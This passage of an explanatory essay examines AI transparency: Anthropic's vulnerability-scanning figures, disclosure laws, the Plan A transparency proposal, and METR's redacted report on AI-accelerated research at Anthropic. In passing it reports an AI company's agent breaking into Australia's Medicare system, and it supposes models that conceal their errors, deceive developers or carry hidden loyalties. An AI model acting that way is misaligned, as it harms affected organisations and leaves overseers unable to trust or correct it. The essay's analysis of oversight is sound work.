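| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

Outside firms had confirmed only 1,862 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them to maintainers. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 without this check, so some of them may be false alarms. It had also confirmed many flaws that it hadn't yet reported, and it blames the delay on a shortage of people to check findings and write reports.

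*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that Anthropic's dashboard had shown 421 fixes in September. The total therefore rose by 208 in about eight weeks, or 26 a week. At that pace, maintainers would need more than three years to fix the other 4,458 reported flaws. Some of those reports are duplicates or mistakes and won't need fixes. But open-weight models trail the best closed models by months, so attackers may be able to find many of the remaining flaws long before maintainers fix them.

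The best-known criticism, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counts only 217 fixes, 15 of them since September. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that 217 is the number of entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public list, whereas 629 includes every fix that maintainers have released, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. The larger figure is the better measure of protection. Cornelißen also points out that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and ends its article with an advertisement.

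Other parts of the criticism are better supported. Garrity, who also wrote the VulnCheck article, looked at flaws that both Claude and maintainers had rated, and found that Claude rated 91.5% of them critical or high in severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. The developers of curl, a program for transferring data, have assessed 25 of the 34 published reports they received from Anthropic's scanner. They judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities and rated the other six low in severity. Checking false alarms leaves maintainers less time to work on real flaws.

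The number of entries marked as duplicates rose from 2 in September to more than 1,600 in November, over a fifth of the list. VulnCheck thinks this suggests that other people are finding and fixing flaws that are still in Anthropic's queue. Some of the duplicates may be flaws that Claude found twice, and Anthropic updates the list in large batches, so the rise may have been more gradual than it looks. But Garrity had already found 18 flaws that maintainers fixed before Anthropic reported them. If friendly researchers can find these flaws independently, attackers probably can too.

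VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. Most of the flaws may have been unimportant, or defenders may have fixed the important ones in time, but the published figures don't show which.

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objects that Anthropic withheld the details and asked people to trust it. If Schneier is right about the model, restricting it gave defenders little or no head start. If Anthropic is right, defenders did get a head start, but the open-source projects had too few people to check reports and write fixes quickly enough to use it.

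Anthropic has since changed both programmes. Todd (2026) reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that in October it merged Glasswing with another scheme into three levels of access. Anthropic also offers free scans to projects that ask for them (*Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026). This at least directs reports to maintainers who want them, but it leaves those maintainers with more of the checking.

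### Letting rivals see everything

Glasswing's partners received a model but not the method behind it. *Plan A* (July 2026), by Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, proposes nearly the reverse, a deal between the United States and China under which companies would publish their methods and keep their weights secure. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would delay superintelligence until 2040.

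The plan's central rule is "total research transparency". In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Cotra (2026) summarises it as letting everyone see almost anything that any AI researcher can see, including training code, model designs and measurements of how performance improves with scale. Anyone could also run any experiment that a company's own researchers can run. If one government or company disliked what another was doing, it could object and negotiate a ban.

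The weights would stay secret even from the researchers, who could run experiments on a model but not copy it. Customers' data and a small amount of other sensitive information would also stay protected. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains that the rule would cover data centres that train frontier models, while those that serve customers would remain private.

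Cotra's case for this draws on her work at METR, where she had just helped assess the risks of AI systems at four companies. The investigators had to justify each question in advance by linking it to a particular danger. They could ask whether a model reasoned in a form that people can't read, but they couldn't ask a company to describe its training in detail and then follow up on whatever looked odd. Lawyers and press officers reviewed the answers. For months, only a small group within METR could discuss all the evidence, and when more people saw it, they raised points that the group had missed.

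With full access, researchers wouldn't need to know in advance what they were looking for. Checking whether a company had broken a rule would also be simpler, because competitors with the right expertise could look for themselves and would have a strong incentive to complain. A company would also find it much harder to train a hidden loyalty to itself into a model that governments and armies rely on.

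Cotra acknowledges that governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable trade secrets, and that the United States would give up much of its lead over China. She expects a more limited system based on outside auditors, and warns that it would leave people less able to tell whether they can trust the models.

Plan A's openness depends on the rest of the deal. A company that published all its methods while the race continued would bring more rivals close to the front, which was Bostrom's worry. The AI Futures Project wants the two governments to limit the development of new methods, partly so that there are fewer dangerous ones to copy. It also expects companies to race less if they can't keep discoveries to themselves, although being the first to use one could still be worth a lot.

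A covert project outside the agreement could still use the published methods. The AI Futures Project guesses, very roughly, that about 67% of progress in methods would leak under total transparency. It puts the figure at 47% if developers worked inside guarded sites and published only redacted reports, and at 14% if researchers couldn't leave or communicate with the outside world. If these guesses are roughly right, the middle option would give up most of the public scrutiny, and nearly half of the progress would still leak.

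Total transparency might also discourage some useful research. A company may be less willing to test how badly its model can misbehave if everyone will see the results immediately. The two governments could require such tests, but they would first have to know which ones to ask for.

### What the law makes companies publish

No current law comes close to Plan A. California and New York have the strictest US rules for frontier developers, and those rules mostly concern evidence about risk. The European Union asks for more information about methods, but most of it goes to officials.

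California's SB 53 (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they also have to publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. They don't have to publish the model's size, training data or training method.

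New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) says that the governor reportedly threatened to veto the original bill or replace it with California's law, and that the compromise copied much of the Californian text. The version on the New York State Senate's website repeals the original article and replaces it with a new one. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the state's Department of Financial Services has broad power to add detailed rules, so New York may eventually require more than California does.

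The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, and developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Developers must publish a summary of the content they used for training, including the main datasets and the web domains they copied most from, but they don't have to list every individual work. The EU's AI Office can also ask for technical documentation that covers the model's design, size, training method and computing power. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

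| Law | What the public gets | What only officials get | What companies can withhold from the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Risk framework and summaries of risk assessments | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months, and critical incidents within 15 days | Trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security |
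| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | Safety incidents within 72 hours | The same categories as in California |
| EU AI Act | Summary of training content | Technical documentation on request, and serious incidents involving the most powerful models | Trade secrets and confidential business information |

California requires a company that redacts information to describe what kind of information it was and why it was removed, as far as the company can without revealing it. The company must also keep the full version for five years, so that an investigator could later check whether the reason was honest. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* confirms that New York also requires companies to justify redactions and keep records. But both states accept a trade secret as a sufficient reason, so a redacted passage may contain nothing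 dangerous.

The EU asks AI companies to publish little but to tell officials a lot, and the officials must keep trade secrets confidential. Companies that follow the EU's voluntary code of practice sometimes have to publish summaries of their safety documents, but they can leave out commercially sensitive material and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

Confidential reporting gives evidence to people who can act on it without helping attackers. It works only if the law covers the right events. Under California's SB 53, a critical incident must involve death or injury, catastrophic harm, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. Apparently none of these occurred when OpenAI's agent broke into Australia's Medicare system, so a company in the same position probably wouldn't have to report the break-in.

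The public will also learn little about the incidents that companies do report. SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law. From 2027 the state will publish an annual summary that combines the details of the incidents and leaves out the companies' names. Officials may pass individual reports to the legislature but don't have to. So voters can see that a reporting system exists, but they can't judge whether the regulator responded well.

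### Publishing one number

The computing power used to train a model is one detail of method that companies could publish at little risk. Ritchie (2026) argues in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that they could do so immediately, because they already calculate the figure for regulators. Publishing it would help people judge how fast AI might advance, because computing power grows only as fast as companies can build chip factories, data centres and power supplies, whereas better training methods could spread through the industry much faster.

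Suppose a new model performs as well as its developer could have expected from 12 times as much computing power with the old methods. If the developer used 6 times as much, better methods account for the remaining factor of 2. If it used only 1.5 times as much, they account for a factor of 8, and progress depends far less on building more computing capacity. According to Ritchie, outside estimates of computing power can be wrong by a factor of 30, so these estimates can't distinguish the two cases. For about half of all models, including almost every leading one released in the past year, researchers can't estimate computing power at all.

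Google's objection that exact figures could help others copy its systems is partly right. A rival that learned a model had needed surprisingly little computing power would know that a more efficient method existed and might look harder for it. But the rival couldn't learn the method from the figure, and a criminal without a data centre couldn't use the figure at all. Rounding it to the nearest factor of two would reveal even less and still let readers distinguish the two cases in the example.

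Companies would also have to count compute in the same way. SB 53 offers a starting point, because its threshold includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Even so, a company that used a lot of compute on failed experiments before a small final run would look more efficient than it was.

### Taking one item at a time

Deciding what to publish is easier one item at a time, such as a single number, test result or piece of code, because different parts of a project can need different treatment. Companies and their critics often argue instead about whether "the research" as a whole should be public.

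Suppose a developer finds that a new training method makes its model cheaper to run but also makes it hide its mistakes more often. The discovery has at least two parts, the instructions for the method and the finding about its side effect.

The developer can first identify who would gain from publication. Rivals with enough chips could use the recipe to build cheaper models, which might also hide their mistakes. Attackers without chips would gain almost nothing from the recipe or the finding. The finding would mostly help other developers test their own models for the same fault, though they would also learn from it that a cheaper method exists.

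The developer then has to estimate how long silence would keep the recipe from those rivals. If three other companies are working on similar methods, it may be a few months, and the developer should say what it will do in that time, such as looking for a way to remove the side effect. If it has no such plan, the delay more clearly protects its profits than the public.

Staying silent can also harm people. Another company may discover the same method without noticing the side effect, and its customers will rely on a model that conceals errors. The developer's own customers may already be relying on one.

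Finally, the developer can look for the smallest disclosure that would prevent most of this harm. It could publish the finding, the size of the effect and the method used to measure it, and give the recipe only to outside evaluators under a confidentiality agreement. It could also publish a hash of the recipe and a date for reconsidering the decision. Other developers would know what to test for, and evaluators could verify the finding.

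The same procedure gives different answers for other items.

| Item | Who would gain most from full publication | How long silence might protect people | Who loses from silence | Smaller disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a model that is good at hacking | Attackers who couldn't train one | Until a similar open-weight model appears, perhaps months | Researchers who want to study it | Monitored access |
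| Unfixed software flaw | Attackers who hadn't found it | Until someone else finds it | Users who could protect themselves | Details to maintainers, hash to everyone |
| Total computing power | Forecasters, voters and, to a small extent, rivals | Hardly relevant, since few attackers could use it | People planning for AI's effects | Rounded figure |
| Results of a failed safety test | Customers, regulators and other developers | Hardly relevant, unless the result reveals a usable attack | Anyone exposed to the model | Results without the current test questions |
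| Break-in by a company's own agent | The organisation affected | Until that organisation fixes the weakness | The organisation, if nobody tells it | Immediate private warning, public account after the fix |

The estimates in such a table will often be wrong, and the company filling it in has a stake in some of the answers. Writing them down at least lets a regulator or evaluator challenge a particular estimate, such as the number of months, instead of a general appeal to safety.

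Items that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. Before publishing an item, someone therefore has to compare it with what the company and its rivals have already released. That person also has to know about the secret items, so an outside reviewer needs confidential access.

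## Judging a report whose evidence has been withheld

When an outside reviewer reads a developer's secret evidence under a confidentiality agreement, everyone else has to take the reviewer's word for what it shows. METR, the non-profit that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, published a report based on such evidence on 5 November 2026. It had spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

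AI companies now use their models to help build the next ones. If this makes progress much faster, safety research and legislation may not keep up.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two to three full-time staff working inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews with employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

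METR called its access unprecedented. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from METR's report saying that the access included forecasts for a future model. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR also neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models itself.

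METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has clear instructions and a result that someone can grade. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast, and Brinsa adds that the team wasn't unanimous. AP (2026) reported the finding more broadly, saying that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. Much useful work isn't well specified, and METR was unsure how far the gains carry over to it.

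### What readers can check

The main measurement METR could publish uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, so in the past year the company made about two years' worth of progress at its old pace.

METR gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but this covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate also depends on choices in the analysis, such as what to assume about the difficulty of the tests. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Brinsa reports that METR thought most of these choices fitted the data about equally well.

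When METR included models from all developers in the analysis, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the usual method may have understated Anthropic's earlier scores, or that Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than its rivals do. Progress before late 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look more impressive. However, the scores of unreleased models made a lasting change look more likely. Mowshowitz notes that anyone who knew only about the released models could have attributed the rise to a single jump with Claude Mythos. Anthropic let METR publish the evidence against that explanation.

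METR guesses that AI caused most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much was due to AI.

Outsiders can still reason from the published figures. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, does so in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She assumes that progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better methods. If methods had supplied half of Anthropic's earlier progress, and computing power kept growing at the old pace, methods would have to improve three times as fast for the overall pace of progress to double.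 If methods had supplied two-thirds, the figure would be 2.5 times. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times to allow for further uncertainty.

Cotra then assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding new methods. In her model, the speed of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to work 4 to 9 times as fast as before. New ideas also get harder to find as people use up the easy ones, which brings her estimate to about 10 times.

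In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work. This matches Cotra's figure, but the match proves little. Staff voted with emoji reactions, METR treated the result as very loose evidence, and Cotra calls her own figure very uncertain. METR saw Anthropic's estimates of how fast its methods were improving but couldn't publish them, so readers can't use them to test the first step of Cotra's calculation.

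### What Anthropic removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes an agreement under which Anthropic could remove any information that wasn't already public. METR could disclose any removals and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing information. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table below lists the main items that Bot Mutiny and Brinsa describe, and two things that METR never assessed.

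| Evidence | Did METR see it? | Can readers see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Overall conclusions | Yes | Yes |
| Trend in test scores, including unreleased models | Yes | Yes |
| Staff polls and some remarks from interviews | Yes | Yes |
| Key intermediate measures | Yes | No |
| Estimates of how fast methods are improving | Yes | No |
| Details of bottlenecks and forecasts | Yes | No |
| Split of computing power between safety and capabilities | Anthropic dropped the check before METR reached a conclusion | No |
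| Behaviour of unreleased models in METR's own hands | No, and METR did not ask | No |

Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is believable for most of these items, because a rival that knew what was slowing Anthropic down, or which kinds of research were producing results, could plan its own work better. But Anthropic's worry here is about competitors with large data centres, and a criminal with a laptop could not use a forecast of Anthropic's next model.

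Keeping such information from rivals makes the public safer only if faster rivals are dangerous. Bostrom gave a reason to think they are, and Anthropic's leaders want the industry to slow down. The redactions also protect Anthropic's lead while it prepares to sell shares to the public. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for the company's safety policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

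METR recorded this reasoning without endorsing it, and told readers that they had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure what to make of it. Withholding such evidence is a more serious loss than withholding a single clear measurement, which one honest reader could report to everyone else. Experts could reasonably interpret the redacted evidence in different ways, but readers of the public report get only one team's interpretation.

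### Two versions of the August risk report

Anthropic had published its own account of the same subject on 14 August, in a risk report covering February to July. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, the report was 186 pages long and the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before. METR also read the private version.

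In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the company's private version put the central estimate just below 2 and described it as more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's main indicators pointed to an acceleration of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

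The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. Cotra summarises it as overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI plausibly the cause. Anthropic's public wording put the company clearly below that threshold. Nobody can measure the acceleration precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2.1, so the company's private doubt was more useful information than its public wording.

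That doubt also seems unlikely to have helped a competitor. Rivals already knew from the public version that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and a sentence about crossing 2 does not describe a method. A reader who assumed that Anthropic had left out only trade secrets would have been wrong in this case.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the assessment, agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. That week Anthropic told investors that it might imminently meet its threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra argued that it already had. On 10 November the company said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. This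 doesn't prove that it had met it by August, but the public learned how close the company was only after outsiders had read the private version.

### Who decides what evaluators may publish

In September, while METR was still at work, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to letting in more outsiders as embedded evaluators. These evaluators work inside a company with access close to an employee's. They would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.

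Amodei also said that evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR, then set out its conditions in an open letter. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) lists them as freedom to publish, the same access as an internal assessor, a direct line to the company's board and protection from retaliation. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell were among the signatories.

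The companies offered less in negotiations than they had promised. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control over publication because they feared that evaluators working inside could carry secrets to rivals. The companies discussed having staff watch the evaluators and forbidding anyone to work inside two laboratories at once. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, relays that the companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October.

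Both companies disputed part of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to approve reports by new evaluators who are still getting to know its models. OpenAI denied wanting a veto over entire reports and said that it usually just removes secret details, and that evaluators could disclose when it had made large cuts. Some laboratories apparently give evaluators more freedom. Stan mentions a contract, seen by Reuters, that lets evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent.

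METR's report appeared three weeks later. Whether it fits Amodei's promise depends on what counts as a key finding. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, including criticism of Anthropic, so the company did not dictate them. But if the key findings include the measurements behind those conclusions, Anthropic had a great deal of editorial control. METR had begun its work in August, before Amodei made the promise, so a fairer test will be the next report by an evaluator whose contract was drawn up afterwards.

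Bot Mutiny notes METR's warning that a willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. A bank supervisor doesn't have this problem, because a bank can't refuse entry to its regulator. A supervisor also works for a public body that can read the bank's secrets and act on them, even if depositors never see them. METR can publish only what Anthropic permits and can't order it to do anything. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, has since proposed making embedded evaluators part of AI legislation, which could make their position more like a bank supervisor's.

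### Parliament asks for the full report

On 27 November Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic to ask for the full text of METR's report and the reasons for the redactions. Pip White (2026), who heads the company's UK and Ireland office, refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White replied that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and called them serious. It also accepted that withholding the evidence "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work", and described this as a trade-off it continues to assess.

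Byrne (2026) replied the same day, under the same title, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted the case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but not for withholding it from a committee that has to scrutinise AI. He added that Anthropic's reasoning strengthened the concern that frontier companies put competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne's distinction is a good one, because Anthropic's stated reason explains why rivals shouldn't read the report, and a parliamentary committee is not a rival. But giving the committee a copy raises practical objections. The committee decides whether to publish evidence it receives, its members and staff could leak the report, and few of them could interpret measurements that Anthropic's own researchers disagreed about.

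Someone with technical expertise could read the report on the committee's behalf. In the same letter, White praised Anthropic's work with the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that already tests the company's models in confidence. The Institute could check whether the redacted evidence supports METR's conclusions and tell the committee yes, no or partly. Rivals would learn almost nothing, and Parliament would no longer depend on a single reader. Mowshowitz backs a more forceful suggestion, that the US Congress subpoena the evidence.

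### When silence is bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that, under certain conditions, buyers should assume the worst when a seller could prove a fact and doesn't.

Suppose that companies' safety records earn grades from 1 to 5, all equally common, and that each company knows its grade and can prove it for free. If every company stayed silent, the public would assume the average, 3, so companies with a 4 or a 5 would reveal their grades. The companies still silent would then have an average of 2, so those with a 3 would gain by revealing theirs. That would lower the average of the remaining companies to 1.5, and those with a 2 would reveal theirs as well. Only companies with a 1 would have nothing to gain by revealing their grade.

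This reasoning weakens when disclosure harms the company. Suppose that proving a grade reveals trade secrets, and that this hurts a company as much as losing 1.6 grades. A company with a 5 still discloses its grade, because it ends up with 3.4 instead of the 3 it would get by staying silent. The public then assumes 2.5 for the rest. A company with a 4 would end up with 2.4 if it disclosed, so it stays silent, as do the companies with lower grades. The public knows only that a silent company has a grade from 1 to 4, so it can't tell a good record from a terrible one.

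Anthropic says that disclosing what it redacted would do harm. If so, readers shouldn't assume either the worst or the best about what was withheld. But a company could reduce that harm by rounding its figures or showing them to fewer people, and if it still disclosed nothing, readers would have more reason to be suspicious.

The theory also assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as good news. In the August risk report, a low figure was reassuring because it kept Anthropic below its threshold. In METR's assessment, the company had mixed interests, because investors might welcome proof that AI was greatly speeding up its research, while regulators might want to intervene. Readers therefore can't tell from the redactions alone whether the hidden evidence points to more acceleration or less.

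People also tend to trust silence more than they should under the theory. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in laboratory experiments published in 2021. One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing, and a second player guessed the number. The first player earned more when the guess was higher, and the second earned more when it was more accurate. Players mostly revealed high numbers and hid low ones, as the theory predicts, but many guessers overestimated the hidden numbers.

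The guessers became more sceptical when they learned the number after each round. Readers of AI reports rarely get this feedback, because most redacted passages stay redacted. The private version of Anthropic's August report is an exception.

### How much to infer from a redaction

A reader can put rough numbers on this suspicion. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a piece of evidence weakens a company's public claim, and that the company redacts such evidence 90% of the time. All the numbers here are invented. How much the reader should conclude from a redaction depends on how often the company also redacts harmless evidence. If that happens 60% of the time, the chance that a redacted passage weakens the claim is

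0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 39%

If the company redacts harmless evidence only 10% of the time, the chance is 79%. So a redaction by a company that is usually open is more alarming than one by a company that hides nearly everything. A single redaction in the secretive company's report is weak evidence of anything, but that doesn't make the company more trustworthy, because its readers have less information overall.

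An evaluator who has read the passage can reduce the doubt if they are free to object. Suppose that when the passage weakens the claim, a free evaluator publicly objects 80% of the time, and an evaluator who is afraid of losing access objects only 20% of the time. When the passage doesn't weaken the claim, both object 5% of the time. The last two columns of the table give the chance that the passage weakens the claim if the evaluator has not objected.

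| Harmless evidence redacted | After the redaction alone | Free evaluator has not objected | Fearful evaluator has not objected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 79% | 45% | 76% |
| 60% of the time | 39% | 12% | 35% |
| 90% of the time | 30% | 8% | 27% |

The approval of a fearful evaluator is worth almost nothing, which is why the dispute about publication rights matters so much.

METR has both approved of redactions and complained about them. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) compared the full text with the public one and judged that the redactions were justified on balance and that Anthropic had marked them accurately. A year later, METR gave no such approval. Readers would learn little from its verdicts if it approved every time.

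Companies can also withhold evidence without marking any redactions. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report only summarized its survey of 16 employees and the company's internal tests and monitoring. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that it had no specific redactions to comment on, and that it did not assess whether leaving out this evidence was appropriate. A reader who judged openness by counting redactions would have thought Anthropic's report more open than METR's assessment, where the gaps are visible.

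In the November assessment, METR was defending its own conclusion, not Anthropic's, and had read the redacted evidence before reaching it, so that evidence is unlikely to plainly contradict the conclusion. Readers have more reason to worry that other experts would interpret the evidence differently, or that evidence METR never received would have changed the picture. The invented calculation doesn't cover missing evidence, because it assumes the evaluator has seen everything relevant.

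### Questions to put to any redaction

It helps to know who removed the passage. A company that cuts evidence about its own conduct has an obvious interest in the result, whereas an evaluator might cut its own test questions so it can reuse them. It also matters whether anyone could overrule the decision. Anthropic could redact METR's report unilaterally, so no neutral person had to agree that each cut was necessary.

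When a company cuts a passage from a report, it should say what harm publishing the passage could cause, who would cause that harm and how long the danger will last. A reason such as "proprietary" could apply to any passage in any report, so it doesn't explain why this one was cut. Anthropic named the harm and the rivals but gave no end date. Its forecasts for a future model will be much less useful to competitors once that model is on sale, and the company could promise to publish them then.

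A report with withheld evidence is easier to judge if we know who else has read that evidence, who chose those readers and whether they could object in public. METR had the right to tell readers that important evidence was missing, and did so. Review of the same evidence by a second group with different views would be more reassuring, since extra readers had already proved useful in METR's earlier assessment of four companies.

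Readers can check how much of a report's conclusion is supported by the evidence they are allowed to see. Public test scores partly support METR's claim that Anthropic is improving its models faster, though they are consistent with anything from a slight increase in pace to almost a tripling. The claim that AI caused about 80% of the increase has much less public support. Cotra notes that METR's reasons for attributing most of the continued acceleration to AI are among the redacted parts. A reader who trusts METR can accept both claims, but has independent grounds only for the first.
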